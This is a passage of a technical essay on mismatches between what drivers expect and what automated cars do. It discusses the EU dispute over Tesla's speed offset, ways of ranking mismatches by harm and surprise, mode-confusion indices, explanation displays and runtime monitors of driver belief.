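In 2026 European regulators publicly disagreed about one such rule. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April and wanted the EU to follow. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the responsible EU committee, recommending a vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). Although the system only partly automates driving, the dispute was about how the car behaves in traffic, not whether its driver understood it.

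The driver could set a "speed offset", a percentage by which the car might exceed the limit. At the time the maximum was 50 per cent, which allowed 150 km/h on a road with a limit of 100, or 45 in a 30 zone, as UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe* explains. The driver and the Swedish authority therefore had different rules for the same car:

driver: G(speed ≤ (1 + offset) × limit)

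authority: G(speed ≤ limit)

If a driver lets the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent and it does 120 km/h on the 100 km/h road, the robustness of her rule is 150 − 120 = +30 km/h, and that of the authority's rule is 100 − 120 = −20 km/h. The car has done what she told it to do and nobody has misunderstood anything, so no display or training could remove this mismatch.

Countries that had approved the system argued that the driver is responsible for its speed. A Danish official told Reuters that drivers have full responsibility, including for keeping to the limit, and an Estonian official gave a similar reason while calling speeding a concern. The Swedish letter, which was about automation in general, warned that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" could undermine the law and the expected safety benefits. These arguments mostly address different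 questions, namely whom to fine and what happens to traffic when thousands of cars can speed on request. *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) added a legal argument from ETSC, a European road-safety council that wanted the EU to reject two of the system's speed functions.

In October Germany's transport minister announced a deal with Tesla to cap the offset at 10 per cent, and RDW approved the change on 3 November, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The worst robustness of the authority's rule improves from −50 to −10 on the 100 km/h road and from −15 to −3 in the 30 zone. Both values are still negative, which means the car can still break the rule, and the request in the letter was to remove that ability. Lautier, in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, writes that Sweden still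 wants no excess. A different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts the country's vote, and in June it was still working out its position.

A later update requires the driver to scroll a control wheel upwards to separately confirm any maximum speed above the displayed value, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. This strengthens the Danish argument, since the driver has now explicitly ordered the higher speed, but it does not address the Swedish argument.

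The new settings could also surprise drivers. The offset returns to zero every time the car starts, and Lautier reports that no release note mentioned this. A driver who chose 10 per cent yesterday may expect 110 km/h today and get 100, which is less harmful than expecting 100 and getting 110. The system's other speed function, which adapts to the surrounding traffic, is harder to write into either formula because the driver hasn't chosen a number. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, noted that this function departs from current legislation.

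An outsider also cannot always tell which function caused a car to speed. A Belgian road-safety group that tested the system before the cap measured an average of 44 km/h on 30 km/h roads, according to Dagens PS's *EU:s OK till Teslas teknik dröjer*. The old offset could explain this speed, since it allowed up to 45 km/h, but so could the traffic function or a misread sign. The speed breaks the authority's rule whatever the cause, but whether it breaks the driver's rule depends on what she set.

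In November, Finland became the eleventh EU country to approve the system. The eleven countries have 15.52 per cent of the EU's population, according to Fakti.bg's *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving*, and approval for the whole EU requires at least 15 countries with 65 per cent of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

### Lawful driving that still surprises people

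A car could obey every traffic law and still alarm the people around it. This is a serious objection to using traffic law as the expectation model, because the law mostly sets limits, and people also expect a certain style of driving within those limits.

Salem and colleagues describe a car approaching a pedestrian crossing where someone wants to cross. Passengers might expect it to stop only if a collision is imminent, while the pedestrian might expect it to slow down early. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, a car braking hard at 6 m/s² needs 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16 metres to stop, while one braking gently at 2 m/s² needs 48. A car that brakes hard at the last moment therefore continues at full speed for 32 metres, or 2.3 seconds, after the gently braking car would have begun to slow. The pedestrian would notice the difference and may well have jumped back onto the pavement. But the car stops before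 the crossing either way, so both approaches satisfy a rule that only requires it to stop for pedestrians.

The car's developers also have to guess what the pedestrian believes. Salem and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that an adult about to cross outside the marked area will wait for the car, but a child may walk out, thinking that she has right of way. A car that drives on is relying on the assumption about adults, which is dangerous if nobody has written it down.

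Salem and colleagues' method, Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis, records such assumptions in an ontology, a formal vocabulary that a program can check for contradictions. It links each manoeuvre the car may perform to the law or other need behind it. They applied the method to two example scenarios under German law and concluded that writing the assumptions down helped to find gaps in the specification. That is believable, but two scenarios chosen by the method's developers are weak evidence that it would find gaps that nobody had already thought of.

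The objection is to the choice of rules, so an analyst can partly answer it by adding rules that aren't law. For the crossing, one could be

G(pedestrian waiting ∧ distance to crossing ≤ 48 → braking)

for a car that approaches at 50 km/h. In a rulebook it would go below avoiding collisions and above the passengers' comfort. The law can't supply the 48 metres, however, so the analyst has to ask people.

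One way to check whether a rulebook matches what people expect is to show people pairs of drives, ask which is better, and count how often the rulebook picks the same one. If people split seven to three on a typical pair, even a rulebook that always sides with the majority will agree with only 70 per cent of individual answers. A score of 65 per cent would then be very good, but it would be poor on pairs where everyone agrees. An analyst can also inflate the score by including easy pairs, such as a crash and a near miss. People who imagine themselves as passengers may well prefer the car that brakes late, so the panel should also include people who imagine themselves as pedestrians.

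## Measuring how large and how dangerous a mismatch is

An exhaustive search can return hundreds of mismatches, and the analyst has to decide which to deal with first. The number of violations is a poor guide to danger because it depends on how finely the analyst divided the model. If someone adds the windscreen wipers to the model of the made-up car, the mismatch on the unpainted road appears twice, once with the wipers on and once with them off. If they also divide speed into ten bands, it appears 20 times, while a mismatch that occurs only at a standstill appears twice, though neither is more dangerous than before.

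The totals for each kind of flaw are just as elastic. Byrnes and Sturton listed eight violations of operator authority in the cruise-control standard, but they counted each violation under only one property. If the 84 violations of determinism and consistent behaviour counted here too, as their ordering of the properties implies, the figure would be 92. (That ordering doesn't always hold, so the right number is probably somewhere in between.)

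Counting causes is better than counting individual mismatches. The analyst repairs one mismatch in the model, repeats the search and treats everything that disappears as one problem. Grouped this way, the 116 violations in the standard come down to seven ambiguities, which still need to be ranked. Comparing safe starting conditions gives only a yes or no for each mismatch. Counting dangerous scenarios gives a little more detail. Expecting Following when the car was in Speed Control could cause a crash in six of the eight scenarios, and expecting Hold when it was in Standby could cause one in only two. But in both of those the car in front accelerates, which happens whenever a queue moves off, so a useful ranking has to take account of how often each situation arises.

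### The chance of harm

A Markov chain is a transition system with a probability on every transition, where the probability depends only on the current state. The made-up car needs four numbers, all invented here:

- The steering drops out silently in 2 per cent of hours driven.
- The driver misses the change to the grey symbol 30 per cent of the time.
- If she has missed it, she has a 10 per cent chance of noticing in each later second.
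- In each of those seconds, there is a 2 per cent chance that the road bends and the car needs steering.

Harm here means that the car needs steering and nobody is steering. Let h be the chance that this happens before she notices. In the first second, the road bends with probability 0.02, she notices with probability 0.10, and otherwise she is back where she started with the same chance h ahead of her. So

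h = 0.02 + 0.88 × h

which gives h = 0.02 / 0.12, or one in six. The chance of harm per hour is

0.02 × 0.30 × 1/6 = 0.001

or once in 1,000 hours. The next table changes only her chance of noticing.

| Chance of noticing, per second | Chance that the bend comes first | Harm per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.2 |

The manufacturer can take the first number from its cars' logs and the last from maps. The other two have to come from experiments with drivers, and they are the least certain. In Ford's 2018 test, 80 per cent of drivers missed a flashing green light, so 30 per cent may be too low an estimate of how many would miss a small grey symbol. If 80 per cent missed it, the car would need an unaware driver to steer 2.7 times in 1,000 hours.

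Mismatches can be ranked by danger even when one input is unknown, if that input is the same for all of them. Suppose the resume button fails to restore steering in one hour out of 1,000, and the driver misses this 90 per cent of the time. That gives 0.15 cases of harm per 1,000 hours, compared with 1.0 for the silent dropout. If the driver is equally likely to notice either mismatch later, the dropout remains 6.7 times as dangerous whatever that likelihood is.

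The model's simplicity can also make it understate harm. It treats dropouts and bends as independent, but a camera may well lose the lane because the road bends. If the chance of a bend after a dropout were 20 per cent per second, harm would be four times as frequent. Using an average for all drivers can also understate harm. If half of them notice with a probability of 19 per cent per second and half with 1 per cent, the average is still 10 per cent, but harm rises from 1.0 to 2.3 cases per 1,000 hours because the slow half do so much worse. The model takes the rate of human error as an input and calculates the consequences, so it doesn't predict the errors themselves.

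### When two road users see different things

The driver's and the car's assumptions about the road itself can also differ. Carr, Wongpiromsarn and Topcu (2023), in *Quantifying Faulty Assumptions in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems*, used Markov models to calculate the effect of such a difference. In their example, two cars, one behind the other, approach a crossing where a pedestrian moves at each step with probability p. Either car may have a human or a machine driver. Each driver estimates p, treats the estimate as true and assumes that the other driver has the same estimate.

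For each estimate, a program computes the best joint plan for both cars. It then keeps only the part of each driver's plan that covers that driver's own car, runs the two parts together with the true pedestrian, and calculates the probability that both cars cross without a collision. Subtracting this from the probability when both estimates are right gives how much the disagreement lowers the chance of a safe crossing.

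Carr and colleagues set the true p at 0.75 and tried 100 pairs of estimates. The results fell into only three levels, because the best plan switches between "go" and "stop" at p = 0.5. So the size of a disagreement is a poor guide to its cost. Estimates of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same behaviour, while 0.45 and 0.55 lead to different behaviour. What an analyst needs to know is how often the two estimates fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If the front driver's falls below it 10 per cent of the time and the back driver's 20 per cent, independently, they disagree in

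0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

or about a quarter of encounters.

The danger also depends on who is wrong. If the front driver underestimates the chance that the pedestrian will move and drives on, the cars won't necessarily crash, even though the driver behind expected a stop. The opposite error, in which the driver behind sees an empty road and doesn't expect the car in front to brake, looks worse. Carr and colleagues blame it for many of the accidents in which people have driven into the back of self-driving cars, but they took this explanation from accident reports and press coverage and don't test it in their calculation.

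In the second example, a fleet of cars crosses a grid of streets while a construction crew blocks one intersection at a time. With two cars, the chance of success was highest whenever the leading car was right about where the crew was working, because its behaviour affected the other car more than the other car's behaviour affected it. A developer could use a result like this to decide which car's perception to improve first. The largest case, with three cars, had 187,522 states. Computing the plans took 85 minutes, and checking them took 100 seconds.

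No people took part. The modelled drivers follow the best plan for whatever they believe, which real drivers don't, and the researchers drew the estimates at random instead of measuring them. They also ran some cases in a driving simulator program, but simulated the perception errors there too. The method therefore measures the effect of a given disagreement without showing that it occurs in real people. *Sharing the World with Autonomous Systems*, a poster by Wongpiromsarn and Topcu for the wider project, describes inferring what a human driver wants from observed behaviour, which would replace one of these assumptions with data.

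### How far the car strays from the prediction

Some mismatches are a matter of degree. For example, a car may brake for a queue as its driver expected, but later than she expected. Engineers who test whether a product behaves like its design model call a close enough match conformance, and conformance can also be used to compare a car's behavior with its driver's prediction. In one common definition, two trajectories conform if, for every point on each, there is a point on the other that is at most τ seconds away and differs by at most ε in value.

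Suppose she expects the car to brake from 20 m/s at 2 m/s², and it does so one second late. While both the predicted and the actual car are braking, the actual speed at any moment is 2 m/s higher than predicted. If τ is one second, however, the two speed curves match and ε is zero. The car also stops 20 metres further on than expected. All three figures are correct, so the analyst has to choose the quantity and the time tolerance before looking at the results.

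The measure needs a numerical prediction, which few people have. An analyst can get part of it in a simulator by asking drivers to press a button when they think the car should start to brake. The measure also doesn't reflect danger unless the analyst adds that information. Those 20 metres are harmless if the queue is 200 metres away but cause a crash if it is 110 metres away, because the car needs 120 metres to stop. The robustness value for traffic rules measures distance from breaking a rule, so its zero point at least marks the boundary between obeying the rule and breaking it. Engineers devised conformance to compare machines with models, and nobody seems to have shown that it predicts drivers' errors.

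Distance also doesn't account for how sure the driver was. A car that ends up 2 metres from where she expected is startling if she was certain of its position to within half a metre, but unremarkable if she had only a vague idea. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022), which compares 18 definitions from brain research, identifies conditions under which distance and improbability behave identically. One example is a bell-shaped forecast of constant width, where outcomes further from the centre are always less probable. When the width varies, distance and improbability can rank the same events differently.

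### How improbable the behaviour was

Researchers at Waymo, a company that runs self-driving cars, tried to measure surprise in real traffic. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, began with an old formula from information theory called surprisal:

surprisal = −log P(what happened)

P is the probability that the observer gave to the outcome beforehand. For their own measure, Residual Information, they compared the outcome with the most likely one:

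Residual Information = log(P(most likely outcome) / P(what happened))

Here are both for a made-up forecast about the car ahead, with natural logarithms.

| What the car ahead does | Forecast | Surprisal | Residual Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane and speed | 90% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Changes lane | 9% | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Brakes hard | 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Surprisal and Residual Information can differ, although they look interchangeable here. If four outcomes are equally likely, surprisal is 1.4 whichever one occurs, and Residual Information is 0. The value of 0 fits better with an experiment by Macedo and colleagues, in which people reported no surprise when the most expected event occurred. Residual Information also avoids the problem with raw counts. To apply surprisal to a position on the road, the analyst has to divide the road into sections, and halving their length adds about 0.7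 to every value. Residual Information is a ratio, so the section length cancels out.

Both measures can be calculated only once the event has happened. A driver can be surprised earlier, when she realises what is about to happen, so Dinparastdjadid and colleagues also compared two forecasts of the same future moment, one made a second or two ago and one made now. The standard measure of the change between them is Bayesian surprise, which averages log(new probability / old probability) over the new forecast. But it can also be high when nobody would be surprised. Suppose a car on the motorway has its indicator on, and the forecast is 50 per cent that it changes lane, 49 per cent that it stays and 1 per cent that it brakes hard. If it then starts to move across, the forecast changes a lot, even though changing lane and staying were both quite expected.

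Their other new measure, Antithesis, adds up the same terms only for outcomes that were unexpected before and have become more likely.

| New evidence | New forecast (changes lane, stays, brakes) | Bayesian surprise | Antithesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car starts to move across | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.6 | 0 |
| Its brake lights come on | 5%, 5%, 90% | 3.8 | 4.0 |

The forecasts came from a neural network trained on recorded traffic to predict where other road users would go. The researchers applied all four measures to two events recorded by Waymo's cars, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. As they expected, Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, so the surprising moments stood out better. The size of its peaks was less dependable. Forecasting 0.2 seconds ahead gave the highest peak for the cut-in and the lowest for the braking, so a peak of 3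 in one event can't simply be ranked above a peak of 2 in another.

The two events were hand-picked, and no drivers reported whether they were surprised, so the events demonstrate the measure but don't test it. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) went further by comparing many versions of such a measure on a public set of driving recordings. The aim was to find scenes in which a self-driving car could surprise others, and the best version had a correlation of more than 0.82 with a model of human preferences. This is good evidence that the measure finds interactive scenes, but it is no evidence about mistakes, because the study used a computer model in place of people and asked only which scenes were interactive.

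Applying these measures to a driver and her own car raises a further difficulty, because the network's forecast represents ordinary traffic and not her beliefs. The analyst has to supply a forecast from the expectation model instead. If a drifting car fails to steer itself back, the surprisal is 3.0 for a driver who was 95 per cent sure that it would and 0.7 for one who thought it could go either way, yet both cars end up in the ditch if neither driver steers. On the unpainted road, the driver who has missed the grey symbol feels no surprise until the car fails to turn. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues note that an unexpected stop on a parallel road is surprising but irrelevant to the driver's task, and they suggest that a traffic conflict should require both surprise and physical closeness.

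A single number also can't distinguish between kinds of reaction. *Beyond Overt Reactions* (2026), a study of people's emotional responses to unexpected behaviour inside a vehicle, separates surprise, confusion and frustration, all of which begin with an improbable event. Surprise passes quickly because the reason for the event becomes clear. In confusion the reason stays unclear, and in frustration the event also blocks what the person wanted to do. Mode confusion fits the second category, so the analyst would also want to know how long the driver remains mistaken.

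### Modes that respond alike

In *An Estimation Method of Possible Mode Confusion in Human Work*, Horiguchi, Fukuju and Sawaragi (2006) of Kyoto University proposed an index of how easily a driver could confuse two modes of an adaptive cruise control. Drivers work out which mode they are in from how the car responds when they press a pedal or a button, so they should mix up modes that respond in the same way. The method describes each mode as a list of numbers recording its responses to the driver's operations. The index is the distance between two lists, and a short distance means that confusion is likely.

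A simplified version for the made-up car counts how many of three responses differ.

| Mode | She lets go of the wheel on a bend | She lifts her foot | She presses "resume" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Car steers | Car holds its speed | Nothing |
| Speed only | Car goes straight on | Car holds its speed | Nothing |
| Standby | Car goes straight on | Car slows | Steering starts |
| Off | Car goes straight on | Car slows | Nothing |

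Assist differs in one response from Speed only and in all three from Standby. The index therefore flags the confusion on the unpainted road without any interviews. But it puts Speed only and Off just as close together, which seems wrong, because a driver who lifts her foot will feel that difference within seconds, while most drivers rarely let go of the wheel on a bend. A better version would give more weight to operations that drivers perform often.

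Horiguchi and colleagues tested their index with drivers using the cruise control in a simulator. They asked the drivers which mode it was in, compared the pattern of wrong answers with the distances, and reported that the experiments supported the idea. A year later, Horiguchi, Fukuju and Sawaragi (2007), in *Differentiation of input-output relations to facilitate user’s correct awareness of operating mode*, again found that drivers confused modes with similar responses. They then changed the design so that the modes responded more differently, and the drivers made fewer mode errors. This is stronger evidence than the comparison alone, because changing the supposed cause changed the number of errors. It still comes from one group of researchers and one kind of cruise control in a simulator.

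The index does not account for danger, how often a mode occurs, or what the driver already believes. In a later experiment, Horiguchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of time delay in user's awareness of ACC system mode transitions*, measured how much a false belief delays a driver's detection of a mode change when the display is correct. Such an experiment could supply the noticing rate that the Markov model needs.

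Researchers testing against human error must first establish that the driver was in error, which is difficult. According to *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, they often infer this from behaviour, assuming that drivers who act suitably know the mode and that the rest are confused. But a driver can act suitably out of habit without knowing the mode. Asking her directly, as the Kyoto researchers did, avoids this problem, though the question may prompt her to think about the mode when she otherwise wouldn't.

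### Choosing a measure

The analyst should start with the probability of harm, since it is the only one of these measures in units that a manufacturer or regulator cares about. For a first pass, the analyst can assume the worst case, in which the driver always misses the change and never notices it later. The silent dropout then causes harm up to 20 times in 1,000 hours, and the failed resume button up to once. A mismatch that stays rare even under this assumption can wait, unless the harm could be fatal, in which case it belongs on a separate list.

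For the mismatches that remain, the analyst should replace the worst-case values with measurements from drivers, starting with the pairs of modes that are closest together on Horiguchi's index. The index is easy to calculate, and of the measures here, it has the best evidence of predicting which mistakes people make. If nobody can take measurements from drivers, the analyst should keep the worst-case values.

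The other measures suit narrower jobs. Conformance distance is useful when the operator has a specific number in mind, such as a following distance. Surprise is good for picking out a few minutes worth watching from thousands of hours of recorded driving. When two road users act on different views of the same scene, Carr and colleagues' calculation can show whether the difference would change what either does. If it wouldn't, the analyst can drop that mismatch from the list.

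## Correcting mismatches and catching those that remain

Once the analyst has ranked the mismatches, an engineer can correct them by changing how the system behaves, what the display shows, what operators learn to do, or what the specification requires. For the made-up car that silently stops steering on the unpainted road, the options might be these:

| What changes | Possible correction | Who could still be surprised |
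|---|---|---|
| Specification | Steering and speed control must always end together | Owners of cars that follow the old text |
| System | When the lines fade, the car also gives up speed control and slows | Drivers behind |
| Display | A chime sounds and a message asks the driver to steer | A driver who misses or misreads the chime |
| Training | The dealer explains that steering stops where the lines end | Anyone who forgets, or who borrows the car |

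### Which correction to try first

The specification is the first thing to check, but changing it is often not the right fix. If it leaves an outcome open, as the cruise-control standard does for leaving Hold, each manufacturer will repair the problem differently. The specification is also the only place to settle a dispute like the one over Tesla's speed offset, where the driver and the authority agree on what the car does. But standards change slowly, and it is tempting to rewrite the text to describe whatever the car already does, which removes the mismatch on paper without helping the driver.

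If the specification is sound, the next option is to change the system's behaviour. This protects drivers who have never read the manual and aren't looking at the dashboard. Airbus took this approach when it redesigned the A320's autopilot. The drawback is that the change can remove a useful function. A car that slowed down wherever the lane markings had worn off would irritate its owner and might be hit from behind.

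A better display keeps the function and gives the operator a missing fact. Heymann and Degani's check helps in choosing between a better display and training. Training could work if a correct user model exists but drivers don't have it, but more training won't help if no user model can be correct, as in the car that silently falls back from hands-free to hands-on.

Training should usually come last. It is cheap and can start immediately, but errors persisted in the Gothenburg study after a careful briefing. Airlines can require training, but carmakers mostly can't. For cars already on the road, it may still be the only option until an update arrives. A procedure is often easier to teach than an accurate model of how the car works, because "keep your hands on the wheel" is right in every mode of a hands-on system. Engineers who make factory machines safe work in much the same order. They design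 a hazard out if they can, then guard it, and use warnings and instructions for what is left.

### Why every change needs a new search

Leveson and Palmer's repair of the MD-88 autopilot created a new mismatch, and a repair to the made-up car can easily do the same. Suppose the engineers change the system so that "lines fade" leads from Assist to Standby. The driver feels the car slow and takes the wheel.

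When the lines return, the old version resumes steering, but the new one stays in Standby. An owner who knows the old version expects the car to steer, so the search outputs the sequence "power button, lines fade, lines return".

The engineers need separate states for a driver who braked and a car that lost the lane, because both currently lead to Standby. Simply letting "lines return" lead from Standby to Assist would create a worse problem than the original. After the sequence "power button, brake, lines fade, lines return", the car would start steering and controlling its speed again even though the driver had deliberately switched it to Standby.

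Changing the training also requires a new search, because it changes the expectation model. A driver who learns that the steering stops where the lines end may conclude that it continues wherever she can see lines, which is false in strong glare. The analyst should therefore repeat the whole search with every expectation model, including the previous software version.

### Explanations during the drive

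An explanation of what the car is doing falls between a display and training, because it appears on a screen but is meant to change what the operator predicts next time.

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a network called CW-Net on a car from Motional, a self-driving company. A learned planner normally turns sensor data into a path without any steps a person can read. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers added a classifier to the middle of the planner to label the scene with concepts such as "close to cyclist", and trained it on 130 million labelled examples. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts to choose the path. The screen shows the person in the driver's seat the same concepts, so the explanation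 is part of the decision rather than a guess made afterwards.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a case that changed an operator's expectations. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the operator assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner had been reacting to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. While the cone was in place, the operator's explanation predicted the same stops the car made, so further observation would not have exposed the mismatch.

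A test with a cyclist was similar, but the mistake was more dangerous. The planner chose a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency function braked at the last moment. Because the car always stopped, the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. After seeing the display, the safety driver became more cautious around cyclists.

Kenny and colleagues also ran larger online studies with non-experts, using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas. MIT News reported when the work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026 that the explanations significantly improved the non-experts' predictions too. The benefit would probably be smaller over a whole day's driving, since people already predict most ordinary manoeuvres correctly.

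The remaining problems concern use by ordinary drivers. According to the researchers' project page, as summarised in The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, CW-Net is a proof of concept limited to a few scenarios and one type of planner, and drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the screen. The labels can also be wrong about the road, as with the stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Seeing such errors is useful to a test engineer, but a commuter with two seconds to act may believe the label.

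### Previews before the drive

AutoPreview, a method from the University of Illinois, lets people learn about an autopilot without giving it control. The person drives while a copy of the autopilot reports what it would do in the same situation and what might follow. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) compares AutoPreview with watching the autopilot drive.

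To test AutoPreview, researchers recruited ten people aged 18 to 30 and showed each a three-minute video from a driving simulator. Five saw the autopilot change lanes, and five saw messages about when it would. Everyone then watched eight five-second scenes and marked the moment when the autopilot would change lanes. The researchers weighted each timing error by how confident the person was. The average weighted error was 0.67 with AutoPreview and 1.09 without it, with a reported effect size of 1.34.

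This result is much weaker than the effect size suggests. The published averages and spreads give a t value of about 2.1, not the reported 2.69, and with ten people 2.1 falls short of the usual threshold on a two-sided test. The weighting is a bigger concern. People who used AutoPreview were less confident, at 0.55 against 0.78. If Shen and colleagues multiplied each error by the confidence, lower confidence alone would shrink the score. Dividing the scores by these confidence levels gives errors of roughly 1.2 and 1.4, which are hardly different. This objection disappears if they computed a proper weighted average, but they don't specify which they did.

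The idea is still attractive for a driver who is about to receive a software update. She could drive her usual route by hand for a week while the new version reports where it would have handed steering back to her. Shen and colleagues point out one limit, which is that the copy reports on situations the driver gets into, and the autopilot itself might never reach them.

### Estimating what the driver believes

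Some mismatches will remain because nobody thought of them or no correction was worthwhile. A runtime monitor, a program that runs while the car is in use, could catch some of them as they happen. This is difficult because the car can read its own mode exactly but can only infer what the driver believes.

*A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Janssen, Boyle and colleagues, 2019) proposes using a hidden Markov model to describe which mode a driver thinks the car is in. The driver's belief is the current state of a Markov chain. Nobody can observe that state directly, so a program estimates it from evidence that depends on it.

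For the made-up car, a monitor could work as follows.

1. It reads the car's mode. The lines have just faded, so the car has gone from Assist to Speed only.
2. It uses the expectation model to work out what the driver would believe if she missed the change, which is that the car is still in Assist. Past data give a 30 per cent chance of this.
3. It observes her hands and eyes, and adjusts the estimate.
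4. It asks whether the two states give different answers to a question that matters. In this case they do, because only in Assist does the car steer.
5. If the estimated chance of confusion is high enough, it warns her. Otherwise it allows for the chance that she has noticed by herself, and repeats the process a moment later.

The adjustment in step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | she missed it) / P(evidence | she noticed it)

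A 30 per cent chance that she missed the change is odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. Suppose that her hands stay off the wheel, as they do for 80 per cent of drivers who missed the change and 10 per cent of those who noticed it. The odds rise eightfold to 3.4, or 77 per cent. If she also looks away from the road, which is four times as likely if she missed the change (again an invented figure), the odds rise to 13.7, or 93 per cent.

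The last figure is too high if both observations have the same cause. A driver reaching for a phone takes her hands off the wheel and her eyes off the road at the same time, so the monitor shouldn't count these as independent evidence. She may also know that the car isn't steering. A warning would still help her, but a manufacturer that logged the event as mode confusion would correct the wrong thing.

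Gaze carries some information about the mode. In a simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people shifted their gaze on a tablet less often when they drove manually than during automated driving or the handovers between the two. But the probabilities in step 3 also depend on the surroundings. *Gaze-Based Indicators of Driver Cognitive Distraction* (2025) warns that traffic and the use of adaptive cruise control may affect gaze, and *EyeCue* (2026) notes that the same gaze pattern may reflect different mental states in different scenes. A monitor therefore needs data on the road as well as the driver's eyes.

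Most in-car cameras are not used to detect whether a driver misunderstands what the car is doing. *Driver-Net* (2025), for example, combines three cameras that record the driver's head, hands and posture to estimate whether the driver is ready to take over. A driver can be fully ready and still believe that the car is steering when it is not.

Pilots give a monitor more information, because they enter targets. Lyu's method, in *Fight deck human-automation mode confusion detection*, compares the target value with the aircraft's current state to infer the pilot's intention, uses a kind of hidden Markov model to infer the automation's intention, and reports confusion when the two differ. Whether a monitor detects a conflict can depend on which target it uses. In the A320 incident, the pilots were descending with the altitude selector set above their current altitude. A monitor that used only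 the selected altitude would infer that they wanted to climb and find no conflict when the autopilot climbed, whereas one that used their chosen vertical speed would detect the conflict immediately.

### Missed confusions and needless warnings

The monitor can fail to warn a confused driver, or it can warn one who knows exactly what the car is doing. If a needless warning costs c and a missed confusion costs m, it should warn when the chance of confusion exceeds

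c / (c + m)

If a missed confusion is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is a 1/51 chance of confusion, or about 2 per cent. After a dropout, that chance is already 30 per cent before the monitor processes any data, so a simple chime at every dropout would work just as well.

The next table compares the options over 1,000 hours. At the invented rates used earlier, there are 20 dropouts in that time, and the driver misses six of them. The table assumes that the monitor detects 90 per cent of confusions and wrongly warns after 10 per cent of the dropouts that the driver noticed. If the monitor runs all the time, it also gives a needless warning in one of every 1,000 seconds.

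| When the driver gets a warning | Confusions caught | Needless warnings |
|---|---|---|
| At every dropout | 6 | 14 |
| After a dropout, if the monitor estimates that she missed it | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| At any time, if the monitor estimates that she is confused | 5.4 | About 3,600 |

A monitor that runs all the time doesn't work well at this error rate because confusion is so rare. The list of mismatches from the exhaustive search solves much of this problem by showing when the monitor needs to run. With only 20 dropouts in 1,000 hours, the chime is still the better choice, since it catches every confusion (if she hears it) and bothers her only once in 50 hours. In a car that lost the lane ten times an hour, she would soon stop listening to a chime, and the monitor would be the better choice despite its occasional misses.

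A monitor's drawbacks also change with use. Each needless warning makes the next one easier to ignore. If the monitor works well, a driver may come to rely on it and take silence as proof that the car is steering. The monitor is then part of the system, so the expectation model for the next search needs to include the driver's belief that "it will warn me if I'm wrong."

A car could also respond by adjusting its level of automation. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose doing this continuously, based on the driver's state, the complexity of the surroundings and the vehicle's abilities. They score the driver's and the vehicle's shortfalls from 0 to 1, and treat the situation as high-risk if the two scores add up to more than 1. The proposal is purely theoretical so far. An alert driver with a false belief about the car has no shortfall on this measure, and the automatic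 adjustments could add to mode confusion because each is another mode change that she didn't ask for. Halin and colleagues argue that gradual transitions would give her time to adapt her mental model.

### Reading surprise from the driver's face

A car could look for signs that its behaviour has just violated a person's belief, instead of estimating what the person believes. *Beyond Overt Reactions* tested whether surprise, confusion and frustration look different. Thirty people sat in a simulated self-driving car and played a word game while they asked the car for music, ordered food or received alerts. The system behaved correctly twice, then did something unexpected, then recovered. When asked for music, it played an artist with a similar name to cause surprise, played an unrelated artist to cause confusion, and kept tuning to stations such as a weather channel to cause frustration.

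Ratings from 27 of the participants broadly confirmed that the events had their intended effects. People found the confusing and frustrating events more unexpected and less clear than the surprising ones (p < 0.0001), but rated the confusing and frustrating events alike except on frustration. (The paper labels some comparison values as means, but they reach 9.98 on a seven-point scale, so they are presumably test statistics.) Parted lips were the best facial sign of an unexpected event, and blinking was among the features that separated surprise from confusion (p = 0.041 for its peak intensity).

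The researchers tested more than a hundred combinations of features and statistics, so some of these differences could be chance. Some participants barely reacted, and the study did not build a detector. None of the events involved a driving mode. Even a perfect detector would be late on the unpainted road, because the driver's face shows nothing until the car fails to turn. Such a detector seems more promising as a way to collect mismatches for engineers to study afterwards.

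### Failures that the car doesn't detect

A monitor that compares the driver's belief with the car's mode will miss a failure by the car to detect a pedestrian. The car is in the correct mode and the driver knows it, but the car gives no warning because its software has detected no problem. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a display could help with such silent failures.

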